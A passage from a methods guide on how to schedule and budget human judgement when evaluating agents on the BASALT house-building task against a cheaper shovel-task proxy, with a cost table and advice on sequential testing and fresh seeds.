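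*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential testing to comparisons between two robot policies. The method suits BASALT because BASALT's judging page already updates the ratings after every answer. Each answer should still come from a different seed, as in the fixed-size test.

### When to pay for human judgement

Human judgement is most useful when the developer is about to make a decision that the proxy can't make reliably. For a method aimed at house-building, a reasonable schedule looks like this:

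| Stage | What people judge | Answers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relying on the shovel task | The starting agent and eight versions with one large change each | 405 | $1,970 |
| While tuning on the shovel task | Nothing | 0 | $0 |
| After tuning | The best three frozen settings, each trained on houses | 135 | $660 |
| Final check | The winner against the comparison method, on new seeds, with a sequential test | 130 to 220 on average | $620–1,060 |

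This comes to about $3,300 to $3,700, compared with at least $65,000 for having people test 50 settings one by one. The final check has to use new seeds and new answers because the winner of a three-way comparison may have won partly by luck. The developer should bring the judges in early if signs of over-optimisation appear during tuning.

The developer doesn't have to repeat the first stage for every method, but it is worth repeating when they move to a different kind of agent or start making a different kind of change. Each later round of judging adds new pairs of shovel and house results. Because the finalists all have high shovel scores, the correlation between shovel and house results will look weaker among them than it is across all the candidates. Adding one randomly chosen candidate to each shortlist makes the data more useful and costs about $220.

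If the budget covers only one of these stages, it should be the shortlist. The validation stage uses three times as much of the budget, and it would give the developer a better idea of the proxy's quality but no judged houses from the finished method. The shortlist improves the final choice even if scores on the shovel task turn out to be unrelated to the quality of the houses.
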